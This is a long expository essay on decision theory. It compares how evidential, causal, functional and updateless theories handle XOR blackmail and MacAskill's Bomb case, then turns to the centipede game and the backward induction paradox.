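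EDT nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has arrived, because the agent then compares losing $1,000 in a house without termites with losing $1,000,000 in a house with them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own desires perfectly and expects to pay.

The exception is an EDT agent that gives zero credence to paying. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT, refusing is then the only act left to consider, so the agent refuses and does well. Following Joyce, they object that a correct theory should not need someone else to work out the best act and convince the agent that it will choose it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions their definition of EDT, since many philosophers deny that an act with zero credence has an undefined expected value. But defining that value would make EDT do worse here. If the agent still trusts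 the predictor on the supposition that it pays, a Popper function gives termites zero probability on that supposition, and EDT again recommends paying.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying would not get rid of any termites. They differ about what would have happened if the owner had acted otherwise. Suppose that the house has termites, the letter arrives and the owner refuses. To imagine having paid instead, the owner has to change at least one of three facts: the house has termites, the letter came, and the predictor was right. An EDT agent keeps the letter and the predictor's accuracy, and supposes that the house has no termites. A CDT agent keeps the termites and the letter, so it has to imagine that a perfect predictor made a mistake. An FDT agent keeps the termites and the predictor's accuracy, and imagines that the letter never came.

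To see why refusing is the better plan, the owner has to consider a letter arriving at a house without termites. In 99% of cases the house has no termites, and the predictor sends the letter only if the owner would pay, because only then would the letter be true. Planning to refuse therefore saves the owner $1,000 in these cases by preventing the letter. An owner who considered only what can happen to a refuser would consider letters only at infested houses, and would leave the expected saving of $990 out of the calculation.

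Refusing to pay rules out getting the letter in a house without termites, but it doesn't rule out getting the letter at all, since a refuser still receives one in 1% of cases. The letter looks the same in either house, so a single instruction covers both, and the predictor can consult that instruction by asking how the owner responds to the letter. A refuser who receives the letter learns that there are termites but loses nothing by following the plan, since paying would only have added $1,000 to the bill.

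### Making bad outcomes contradictory

Soares defends imagining impossible acts on the grounds that a deterministic program, fully described, cannot output any act but the one it chooses. In the MIRI correspondence, he adds that the purpose of writing such a program is to make the worse acts contradictory, just as a programmer writing tax software arranges a computer so that it can run consistently only by completing the tax return. He concludes that all decision-making power comes from the ability to make outcomes contradictory.

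In XOR blackmail, the owner's choice to pay or refuse determines which two combinations of termites and letter are consistent with the predictor's rule. If an owner who refuses to pay received a letter when her house had no termites, her refusal would contradict the rule. The predictor foresees this and does not send one. Soares writes that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked", and that this is enough. The predictor has to imagine how the owner would act in each situation before knowing which situations are contradictory, and its decision to send a letter depends on what it concludes.

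This explains how an instruction can matter in a situation that never arises. It does not by itself show that the owner should refuse, because paying also makes a bad outcome contradictory, namely getting a letter and having termites. But paying does not reduce the chance of termites; it only ensures that infested houses receive no letter. Soares therefore needs the further premise that the owner cannot control whether there are termites. The owner then has to compare the pairs as wholes, with termites equally likely in both, and refusing gives the better pair by $990.

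The anonymous correspondent, who distrusts problems with perfect predictors, finds a contradiction in this one. If the owner receives the letter and pays, the house must have no termites, so the owner seems able to change whether there are termites now. Paying looks best once the letter arrives, even though never paying looked best beforehand. The correspondent would rather start before the letter, with a stated probability of termites, and check whether the owner can change plans without changing that probability.

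XOR blackmail passes this check. The chance of termites is 1% under both plans, and only the chance of a letter changes, from 99% for a payer to 1% for a refuser. Each plan has a consistent outcome whether or not there are termites, so the predictor can follow her rule with either kind of owner, unlike a predictor who must correctly forecast the choice of an agent who sees the prediction in a transparent box and does the opposite. But the correspondent is right that the owner cannot hold fixed the letter, the state of the house and the predictor's accuracy, and still treat both acts as possible. Anyone who asks what the owner should do given all the facts has to say which facts would be different if the owner acted otherwise, and the three theories disagree about that.

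Soares also replies that the problem does not need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate for each kind of owner. A refuser then receives a letter at an infested house with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and at a termite-free house with the same probability, 0.99 × 0.01. A refuser who has the letter therefore faces an even chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. A payer who has the letter faces about a 1 in 10,000 chance of termites and an expected loss of about $1,100. EDT still recommends paying, although planning to refuse still has the lower expected loss, $10,000 against about $10,980. Under both plans, all four combinations of termites or no termites with a letter or no letter are now possible, so the disagreement between EDT and the other theories does not depend on a contradiction.

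He adds that even 51% accuracy could be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than paying. With the present figures, an EDT agent would refuse, because paying would lower the expected loss from termites by only about $790, less than the $1,000 demanded. It would pay if termites cost more than about $1.3 million.

### After the threat has arrived

Schwarz objects to FDT with a case of ordinary blackmail, in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. According to Schwarz, FDT tells the victim to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. He replies that the threat has already been made, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He admits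 that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that FDT would recommend paying if the demand were small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the break-even error rate for a $1 demand is 1 in 100,000. Schwarz correctly answers that a blackmailer could have a lower error rate. FDT would then recommend that a victim who has received a real threat accept ruin rather than pay $1.

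Soares's argument about contradictions gives this victim no reason to refuse. The blackmailer can make mistakes, she has made one, and refusing now will not make the threat impossible. The case for refusing is that agents who plan to refuse lose less on average, because so few of them receive threats. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he denies that this is the right test. He would compare how well theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, and by that standard the victim should pay.

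The objection is weaker against a blackmailer who predicts perfectly, because she never threatens a refuser and so no refuser suffers by following the plan. When another commenter made a similar point, Schwarz replied that he had meant only cases in which the predictor can be wrong. The objection does not apply to XOR blackmail, because the owner cannot choose whether there are termites, and an owner who accepts this and considers only what paying would cause will refuse.

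Another defence of refusing is that the victim may be unable to tell whether the threat is real. Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent following the best plan acts as if it might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. In a comment replying to a version of this argument, Schwarz says that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That seems a good answer if the blackmailer relies on gossip or a psychological profile, but it is weaker if she runs a detailed simulation that receives the same inputs as the victim, because the simulated victim would have the same reasons to feel sure.

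The MIRI correspondent ends by objecting, much as Schwarz does, that FDT may be best in advance, but that an agent that cares about its own future should do whatever is best once it has the news. Soares answers that anyone who can commit to future behaviour has a reason to commit now to following FDT, and says he has done so. A CDT agent can accept this for problems that have not yet begun. For problems that began in its past, such as retro blackmail, Soares concedes that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent. He appeals instead to people who are still deciding which theory to accept and who find paying the researcher unacceptable.

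Schwarz suggests deterring blackmailers by changing what the agent wants rather than its decision theory. A proud victim who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. The agent then prefers to refuse even after the threat arrives, so its choice matches its plan. Kavka's nation would do something similar if it made itself vengeful. But Lewis warns that if an agent implants a desire in itself that does not fit with its other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. The act satisfies that one desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole.

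## The Bomb case and the nearly impossible observation

Someone who refuses to pay a mistaken blackmailer loses money or their reputation. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes an agent with the same kind of plan who burns to death to save $100.

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but it is the only person left in the universe and will never again face a choice that anyone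 has predicted.

CDT and EDT recommend Right. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so the left box would be empty and the agent would save $100. But the agent can see that the box contains a bomb.

MacAskill argues that this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact such as the presence of a bomb. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

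Before it looks, an agent that knows it would take Left gives almost no credence to ever seeing a bomb. If it does see one, it gives no credence to the Left box being empty, even though the whole benefit of planning to take Left comes from the cases where that box is empty.

### Saving $100 at a tiny risk

Suppose that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that she errs equally rarely whichever plan the agent has. Let L be the loss, in dollars, that the agent considers as bad as burning to death. The average losses are

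Plan to take Left: 10^−24 × L

Plan to take Right: about $100.

Left is the better plan unless L is more than $100 / 10^−24 = $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

A commenter on MacAskill's post suspects that the example exploits a bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, for reasons that have nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the rate is 1%, planning to take Left costs $10 on average and planning to take Right costs about $100. But an agent that sees the fine and takes Left still loses $1,000 when it could have lost $100. MacAskill's objection therefore still applies without the painful death or the tiny probability, though it is less striking.

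### What the error rate leaves open

MacAskill does not specify that errors are equally rare under both plans. The failure rate could be an average over everyone the predictor has studied. Suppose only one agent in 10^20 would take Left, and the predictor is never wrong about the others. She could then be wrong about one Left-taker in 10,000 and still have an overall failure rate of one in 10^24. An agent who planned to take Left would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning, and Right would be the better plan for anyone whose L is above $1 million.

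It is also unclear what the simulated agent saw. As another commenter on MacAskill's post points out, if it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake and that its own response to the bomb did not influence the prediction. UDT recommends Right in this version. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

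A third commenter thinks an agent in this position is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have seen her make an error. If L is $10 million and the agent's credence, before looking, that Left holds a bomb regardless of the prediction is above 1 in 100,000, planning to take Left costs more than $100 on average, so FDT recommends Right. Any real person would have at least that much doubt, which may explain part of the reaction to the example. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubt, and FDT then recommends Left again.

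### When the predictor never errs

In the table, L is $10 million and the error rate falls from row to row. Planning to take Right costs about $100 in every row.

| Error rate | Average loss from planning to take Left | Loss from taking Left on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10^24 | $10^−17 | $10 million |
| 0 | $0 | nobody is in this situation |

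As the predictor's error rate falls to zero, the average loss from a policy of taking Left shrinks steadily to zero. An agent that sees the bomb and takes Left suffers the same loss at every positive error rate, but at zero no such agent exists. The scene is then conditionally consistent, because only an agent that would take Right can be in it. An agent that saw the bomb could deduce that it was about to pay $100, and MacAskill could no longer describe someone who faces the choice, follows FDT and burns.

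Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, argues that the case must involve either uncertainty beforehand, in the form of the predictor's failure rate, or a perfect predictor, which makes it a question about how to treat logically impossible decisions.

It seems odd that a criticism of FDT could hold at every positive error rate but not at zero, since FDT's reasoning is the same in both cases. The instruction also still has content when the predictor is perfect. The agent's procedure returns "Left" for an input that represents the bomb, just as Chris_Leong's refuser has a response to a town he can never reach, and a critic can call "Left" a bad response.

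But MacAskill's complaint is that the agent suffers terribly for no benefit, and no agent does if the predictor's chance of error is zero. Similarly, if theft will never happen, Alice's plan to retaliate is not undermined by how much she would hate to do it. So the complaint about harm seems to lapse, whatever one thinks of the reasoning. This does not help FDT when the chance of error is one in 10^24, because an agent could then burn. Someone who accepts the instruction at zero also doesn't have to accept it at one in 10^24. Seidenfeld objected that a tiny drop in a predictor's reliability should not reverse the right choice, but this drop determines whether anyone ever has to carry out the instruction.

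Some defences of FDT treat a probability of one in 10^24 as zero. An agent resolved to take Left could insist that there is no bomb, since the description of the predictor makes a bomb almost incredible, and people confidently deny things that are far more likely. But the case is contradictory for this agent only if the predictor is perfect. At any positive error rate it is just improbable, so the defender still has to say what the agent should do in the one case in 10^24.

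### Judging a gamble by its losing branch

Demski answers that the agent should still take Left, and that objecting to FDT because of this case is like objecting to a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Another commenter on MacAskill's post, who works at MIRI, compares the objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of putting agents into it, which Demski calls the "construction". On this view, a theory should be judged by how its followers do across the whole construction. In Bomb, this includes all the cases in which a Left-taker finds an empty box.

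The comparison with the passengers fails because they cannot leave the plane once it is falling, while the agent can still pay $100 and live.

The MIRI commenter gives a closer parallel. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. An agent that loses can refuse to pay without consequences, but the predictor pays a winning agent only if she predicts that it would have paid had it lost. Planning to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and planning to refuse is worth nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that an agent that has lost should keep its dollar, so an agent that obeys the principle never collects when it wins. Other commenters make the same point about Parfit's hitchhiker, who already knows he is safe when the time comes to pay. These examples show that agents who follow the principle do worse, but a CDT agent would keep the money in both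 cases and see no mistake.

MacAskill doubts that earlier beliefs are the right standard. Suppose an agent expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that it prefers hummus. By its earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, yet it should obviously take the hummus. Demski replies that the earlier beliefs should be used to compare plans, and by those beliefs "take whichever I turn out to like" is a better plan than "take avocado". This seems to fully answer the sandwich example, where following the best plan and using the latest evidence lead to the same choice. In Bomb they lead to different choices because the predictor's action depends on how the agent would respond to a bomb, even in the cases where the agent never sees one.

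### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Heighn (2025), in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, denies that an FDT agent takes Left knowing that it will burn. Like the victim of a blackmailer who runs detailed simulations, the agent cannot tell whether it is real, because the simulated agent saw the same things. If it is the simulation, taking Left leaves the box empty and saves $100.

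Heighn compares this to waking in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether to take it if the coin came up tails is no use, because the agent can't tell how the coin landed.

The probability that the agent is simulated depends on its plan. Suppose the simulated agent always sees a bomb. If the agent would take Left, a real agent sees a bomb only once in 10^24 cases, so an agent looking at the bomb is almost certainly simulated. If it would take Right, real and simulated agents both nearly always see a bomb, so the agent is about equally likely to be either.

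Even an agent that is almost certainly simulated may have a reason to take Right. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a selfish agent, which reasons that Left will kill it if it is real, and that if it is simulated, it will cease to exist after choosing either box. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. In effect, it requires an agent to care about its copies. Another commenter answers that even a selfish agent would have wanted to bind itself to Left before opening its eyes. That is true, but this agent did not bind itself before it opened its eyes.

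A commenter on Heighn's post raises a more serious problem. Suppose the predictor deduced the agent's choice from a careful study of its brain, without running a simulation. FDT still recommends Left, but the agent has no particular reason to think it might be a copy. The same problem arises if a critic stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, because a conscious agent can then tell it is real. A defender could reply that an agent acting on this knowledge is using information the simulation lacked, which makes the predictor's accuracy hard to explain. That reply doesn't work when the predictor studied the brain instead. Doubt about being real may make the recommendation easier to accept in some versions of the case, but FDT's argument for Left does not depend on it.

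### What the note adds

The note causes a different problem. Another commenter on Heighn's post observes that once notes are possible, the agent needs an instruction for each of three inputs: no note, a note reporting a prediction of Left, and one reporting a prediction of Right. With two possible acts for each input, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans instead of two.

One of the eight plans is to do the opposite of whatever the note reports. A predictor who always left an honest note would always be wrong about an agent with this plan, so she cannot both do that and have an error rate of one in 10^24 for every possible agent. In the commenter's model, notes appear with a fixed probability that has to be tiny, and FDT recommends Right to an agent that finds a note reporting a prediction of Right.

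Whether this is correct depends on what the predictor forecasts. If she forecasts what the agent would do without a note, the agent's response to a note has no effect on where she puts the bomb, and taking Left after seeing the bomb and the note would be pointless. But she could instead forecast how the agent would respond to exactly what it now sees, a bomb together with this note. She would then leave the bomb and the note if the agent would take Right, and an empty box if it would take Left. Drescher's rule repairs the case of the visibly full box in the same way. An agent that contradicts notes no longer makes her task impossible, because she forecasts its response to only one input. FDT then recommends Left, as MacAskill claimed. The commenter has found a flaw in the wording of the case, but MacAskill can correct it and keep his objection.

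### Judging plans and judging choices

Nobody in this exchange disputes that an agent would do well to be a Left-taker before the predictor runs her simulation. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic's reply to Heighn, grants that FDT would be fine as a theory of what kind of agent to be. It denies that agents who already exist have any reason to harm themselves when the harm is guaranteed not to benefit them.

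MacAskill uses chess to explain how the standard that makes an act right can differ from the best procedure for choosing acts. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but "put the king in checkmate" is poor guidance for most moves, and players do better with rules of thumb. He regards CDT and EDT as standards for acts, and FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend it, as a procedure. He proposes instead applying CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, it can be right to be a cooperative person and also right to betray.

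This proposal does not recover all of FDT's advice. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so becoming a Left-taker now would not cause her to leave the box empty. CDT applied to characters recommends becoming a Left-taker only if the agent can still influence her prediction. Demski objects more generally that, in many of these problems, CDT and EDT agents that could choose a procedure for later decisions would choose FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Demski thinks the best procedure should follow the best plans, and the best plans should consist of the best acts.

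Schwarz doubts that FDT always does better even on average. In one of his examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having the child, even though the man already exists. Among people who face this choice, those who follow CDT have much better lives. By Demski's standard, the result depends on where the construction begins. FDT does worse if the construction begins with people who have already been born, but one that begins earlier has to include people who would never exist under the rejected plan.

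CDT can also judge a plan differently from the acts that make it up. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and implementable if it would be rational to take each of its steps when the time comes. In his example, a closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and an open box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees this choice, but not how the coin lands. Before finding out what is in the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor correctly foresaw the number of boxes taken. A bet that the prediction was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

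One-boxing and betting on the predictor's accuracy brings $125, but an agent that chooses a whole plan under CDT cannot settle on this one. If it expects to one-box, it also expects the closed box to be full, and with the contents held fixed, two-boxing and betting against her looks better at $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against her, which is worth $75 on average. An agent that makes the two choices separately can one-box, then bet on her accuracy, and get the $125. Schwarz explains that controlling both choices at once lets an agent get more money from any given box, but makes it likely that the predictor has given it a worse one.

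The best plan can even begin with a step that isn't the best act. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz describes two doors. Behind the left door is $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one the agent would take. The agent expects to go left and has no idea which box it would take. Going right and taking the black box is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, and so is going right and taking the white one, so the plan to go left is best. But if the agent went right, it would get $10, because the money is in whichever box it would then take.

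In both examples, the mismatch arises because CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed while it compares plans. UDT lets the contents vary with the plan. It values the plan to one-box and bet on the predictor's accuracy at $125, and the plan to go right and take the black box at $10. An agent that carries out either plan gets that amount. In Bomb, UDT favours Left because the contents of that box also vary with the plan. The agent burns because it keeps to the plan after seeing the bomb.

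Many people would pay the driver in the desert and still take Right in Bomb. UDT treats the two cases alike, so these people need a principle that separates them. Gauthier's later distinction between assurances and threats suggests that an agent should carry out a plan only if it is still better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The rescued traveller passes this test, since he would be dead without his plan to pay. The agent facing the bomb fails, since it would have lost only $100 if it had planned to take Right. But the agent that has just lost the coin bet also fails, since it would have lost nothing without its plan to pay. An agent that applied the test would keep its dollar, so a good predictor would never pay it when it won.

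## The centipede game and moves a rational player never makes

A player in a game can be certain that his turn will never come simply because he knows how the other player reasons, without any predictor to rule the turn out. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, introduced the best-known example, the centipede game. In a short version, A and B take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. The payoffs, with A's first, are as follows:

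| Turn | Who moves | Payoffs if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 2) |
| 3 | A | (3, 1) |
| nobody stops | | (2, 4) |

Backward induction starts at turn 3, where A gets 3 by stopping and 2 by passing, so she stops. B can work this out, so at turn 2 he expects 1 by passing and 2 by stopping, and he stops. A can work that out too, so at turn 1 she expects 0 by passing and 1 by stopping. She stops at once, although both players would do better if the game reached turn 3.

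B is now certain that turn 2 will not come. But A stops because of what B would do at that turn, so the argument requires a plan for a turn he gives zero credence. If the turn did come, A would have passed, which she never does according to the theory, and B might wonder whether she would pass again. Let q be his credence, after seeing her pass, that she will also pass at turn 3. Passing is then worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to him, which is more than the 2 he gets by stopping if q is above 1/3.

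A can foresee this. If p is her credence that B will pass, passing at turn 1 and stopping at turn 3 is worth 3p to her, which is more than 1 if p is above 1/3. So if a pass would make B doubt her rationality enough, she has a good reason to pass. Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox.

Supposing that player A passes involves no contradiction, unlike supposing that a perfect blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse to pay. We get a contradiction only if we also suppose that A is rational and certain that B would stop.

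### Whether common knowledge refutes the theory

Backward induction in this game requires only that B believe A is rational, and that A believe both that B is rational and that B believes A is rational. Common knowledge of rationality is a much stronger condition, in which both players know that both are rational, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Game theorists had generally assumed that solving such games requires common knowledge. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, describes the paradoxes that follow from that assumption.

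Bicchieri (1989), in *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, derives a contradiction in certain games from the players' rationality and their common knowledge of the theory of the game. In the three-move game, for example, if B has only the few beliefs listed above, he can explain a pass by supposing that A expected him to pass too. Under common knowledge, he knows that she is rational and that she knows he would stop, so he cannot explain the pass. The theory then fails at the turn when B needs it. Bicchieri suggests that this may account for play outside the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own. She also claims that the few beliefs needed for backward induction lead to no inconsistency.

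Dufwenberg and Lindén reply, in *Inconsistencies in extensive games* (1996), that another contradiction follows even from those few beliefs, so common knowledge is not the cause. In the three-move game, A's rationality and her beliefs about B already imply that she stops. The assumption that she passes contradicts them, whether or not B knows enough to notice. Dufwenberg and Lindén deny that such contradictions make play outside equilibrium plausible. They conclude that the description of the players lacks a rule for revising beliefs.

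It is hard to say what the rule should be. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, describe a principle of belief persistence, under which people keep as many of their old beliefs as they can when they learn something new. Their formal version, like conditionalization, does not constrain the new beliefs when the news rules out everything the person thought possible. B is in that position at turn 2. He could conclude that A slipped, or that she wrongly expected him to pass. In either case she will probably stop at turn 3, and he should stop now. Or he could conclude that she is not trying to maximize her payoff, in which case she may well pass again. Each conclusion gives up one old belief, so he cannot choose among them by counting the beliefs he keeps.

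### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, has since proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and the dispute is about what the theorem means.

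Aumann's 1995 proof assumes that each player would act rationally at every one of their turns, including turns they know will not come. Critics objected to that assumption, and Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, shows that the centipede game does not need it. It is enough if the players have common knowledge, at the start, that everyone acts rationally at the turns that actually come. For three moves, the proof runs as follows:

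1. Suppose turn 3 came. A would stop there, and B would know this at turn 2. By passing he would have accepted 1 when he could have had 2, which is irrational. So turn 3 never comes.
2. Suppose turn 2 came. A would know at turn 1 that turn 3 never comes, and so that B would stop. By passing she would have accepted 0 when she could have had 1. So turn 2 never comes either, and A stops at once.

Aumann points out that this argument reasons from what happens before a turn, not from what would happen after it. If some turn is the last that the players could reach, the turn before it should already have been the last. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what B would have done if A, who in fact stops, had passed.

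For the same reason, it gives B no plan. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises, but objects that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if she left it. A theory that doesn't cover what would happen if she left cannot explain why staying is rational.

Binmore illustrates this with an equilibrium that also exists in the three-move game here. In it, A stops and B plans to pass with probability 1/3. A expects 3 × 1/3 = 1 from passing, the same as she gets by stopping. B's turn never comes, so his plan does not affect his payoff. Neither player would gain by changing plans, but it would have been equally rational for A to pass. Binmore argues that this equilibrium matters more for understanding the centipede game than the one in which B always stops.

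Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". As Battigalli and Bonanno explain, knowledge, unlike belief, must be true. If A passes, the players never had common knowledge of rationality in Aumann's sense, so his theorem does not apply to a game in which B gets to move. Binmore later granted in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that a suitable reinterpretation of knowledge can justify Aumann's claim.

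The philosopher Robert Stalnaker showed that common knowledge of rationality at every turn does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's result. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both results are right, because Stalnaker and Aumann interpret "if the player were to reach this turn, he would be rational there" differently. Suppose B now expects A to stop at turn 3. If we imagine that B's turn has come and keep that expectation fixed, only stopping is rational for him. If seeing A pass would have changed his expectation, passing may be rational too. As with XOR blackmail, the answer depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine something that does not happen.

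Philip Reny, like Bicchieri, connects the paradox with the impossibility of common knowledge of rationality in such games. Asheim and Brunnschweiler conclude in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (2022) that even a player who starts with zero credence in irrational play must still treat it as possible. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden discuss a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, where backward induction recommends betrayal in every round. They find this implausible because a player might cooperate early to signal a willingness to continue. They also argue that players are not justified in assuming that everyone will still be rational in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to replace this assumption with a weaker one, that players do not believe they will be irrational later.

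Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, state that when a separate agent makes each move, the argument requires only that each agent know that the agents at later turns are rational. B could then accept that a mistake occurred at turn 1 and still expect a rational choice at turn 3. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, reports critics' charge that the assumptions behind backward induction are implausible, if not incoherent. Balkenborg and Winter's condition answers the charge of incoherence, but whether it answers the charge of implausibility is less clear when A moves at both turns, because B has only seen A do something that B was sure a rational player would not do.

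### Slips and lasting traits

Reinhard Selten, who introduced trembles into game theory, gave each turn its own small chance of error. Suppose A intends to stop at turns 1 and 3, but at each turn she independently has probability ε of continuing by mistake. The game then reaches turn 2 with probability ε, so B can conditionalize on reaching it without dividing by zero. The chance that A errs again at turn 3 is still ε, so B should stop as long as ε is below 1/3. He therefore still plans to stop in the limit as ε goes to zero.

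This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that A sometimes carries out the wrong plan for the whole game. With probability 2ε she passes and then stops, and with probability ε she passes twice. The game then reaches turn 2 with probability 3ε, and B's credence that she will pass again is ε/(3ε) = 1/3, however small ε is. Stopping and passing are equally good for him, so he may pass a third of the time, as in Binmore's equilibrium. Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain that Selten obtained the backward induction result by treating each turn as if it belonged to a separate agent. If the errors apply to whole plans, the result is guaranteed only in games where each player moves once.

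A small doubt about A's character also leads to Binmore's equilibrium. Suppose 5% of people in A's position are generous and always pass, while the rest care only about their own payoff. If B always stopped, only generous people would pass at turn 1, so he should pass too. If he always passed, everybody would pass at turn 1 but only 5% would pass again, so he should stop. In equilibrium, B passes a third of the time, which leaves a selfish A indifferent. Selfish players pass just often enough at turn 1 that a third of those who pass are generous, which keeps B's q at 1/3. In total, 15% of A players pass at turn 1.

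If only 0.1% of people are generous, 0.3% pass at turn 1, and B still responds by passing a third of the time. As the generous share shrinks towards zero, his turn almost never comes, but his plan for it does not change. (David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson used a similar doubt in 1982 to explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.)

Both methods give B's turn a small positive probability, but they recommend different plans. An independent slip at turn 1 is not evidence about turn 3, whereas a generous character affects the moves at both turns. As in the cosmic-ray example, however small the probability of a deviation, the right response depends on what kind of deviation it is.

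Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium allows a deviation to have probability zero. It requires each player to have beliefs at every point of the game and to choose optimally from there on, given those beliefs and the other players' plans. The beliefs must also be limits of the beliefs that trembles would produce as the trembles shrink to zero. In the centipede game, B can see where he is, so he needs only an expectation about turn 3. Sequential equilibrium assumes that A will follow her equilibrium plan there, so B stops. Critics dispute this assumption because it has B expect equilibrium play from someone who has just departed from it.

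### Beliefs for a turn that will not come

*The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) shows why players need beliefs about turns they are certain won't be reached. In its example, applied here to the three-move game, B is certain that A will stop at turn 1. He therefore expects 0 whatever he plans for turn 2, and by ordinary expected value a plan to pass is as good as a plan to stop. A expects him to pass, so she passes. Both players are rational by this standard, each believes that the other is, and so on for every further level of belief. But A's own move brings about the event to which B gives probability zero, and she should realize that he can no longer ignore it once she has passed.

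A conditional probability system avoids this by giving a player a separate set of probabilities for each point the game could reach, including points he is certain it will not reach. These sets must together satisfy the product rule, as Popper functions do. B now has a definite q, and his plan must be the best response to it. But the rule allows any q from 0 to 1 after a pass he was certain would not happen, so the system alone does not determine what he should do at turn 2.

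Common belief in rationality at the start of the game does not ensure that A stops at turn 1. Suppose B is initially certain that A is rational, that she expects him to stop at turn 2, and that she will therefore stop at turn 1. If she passed, he would conclude that she was irrational and would pass again at turn 3, so he plans to pass at turn 2. A knows this plan, so she passes at turn 1, intending to stop at turn 3. B then gets a turn and passes, although neither player began with any credence in irrational play.

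Strong belief in rationality determines what B believes after A passes. A player who strongly believes that another is rational keeps this belief for as long as some rational plan fits what the other has done. Passing at turn 1 and stopping at turn 3 is a rational plan for A if she thinks B is more than 1/3 likely to pass. Passing twice is never rational, because A ends with 2 when she could have stopped at turn 3 and had 3. So B infers that A overestimated the chance that he would pass and that she will stop at turn 3. His q is therefore 0, and he stops. If A foresees this, she stops at turn 1.

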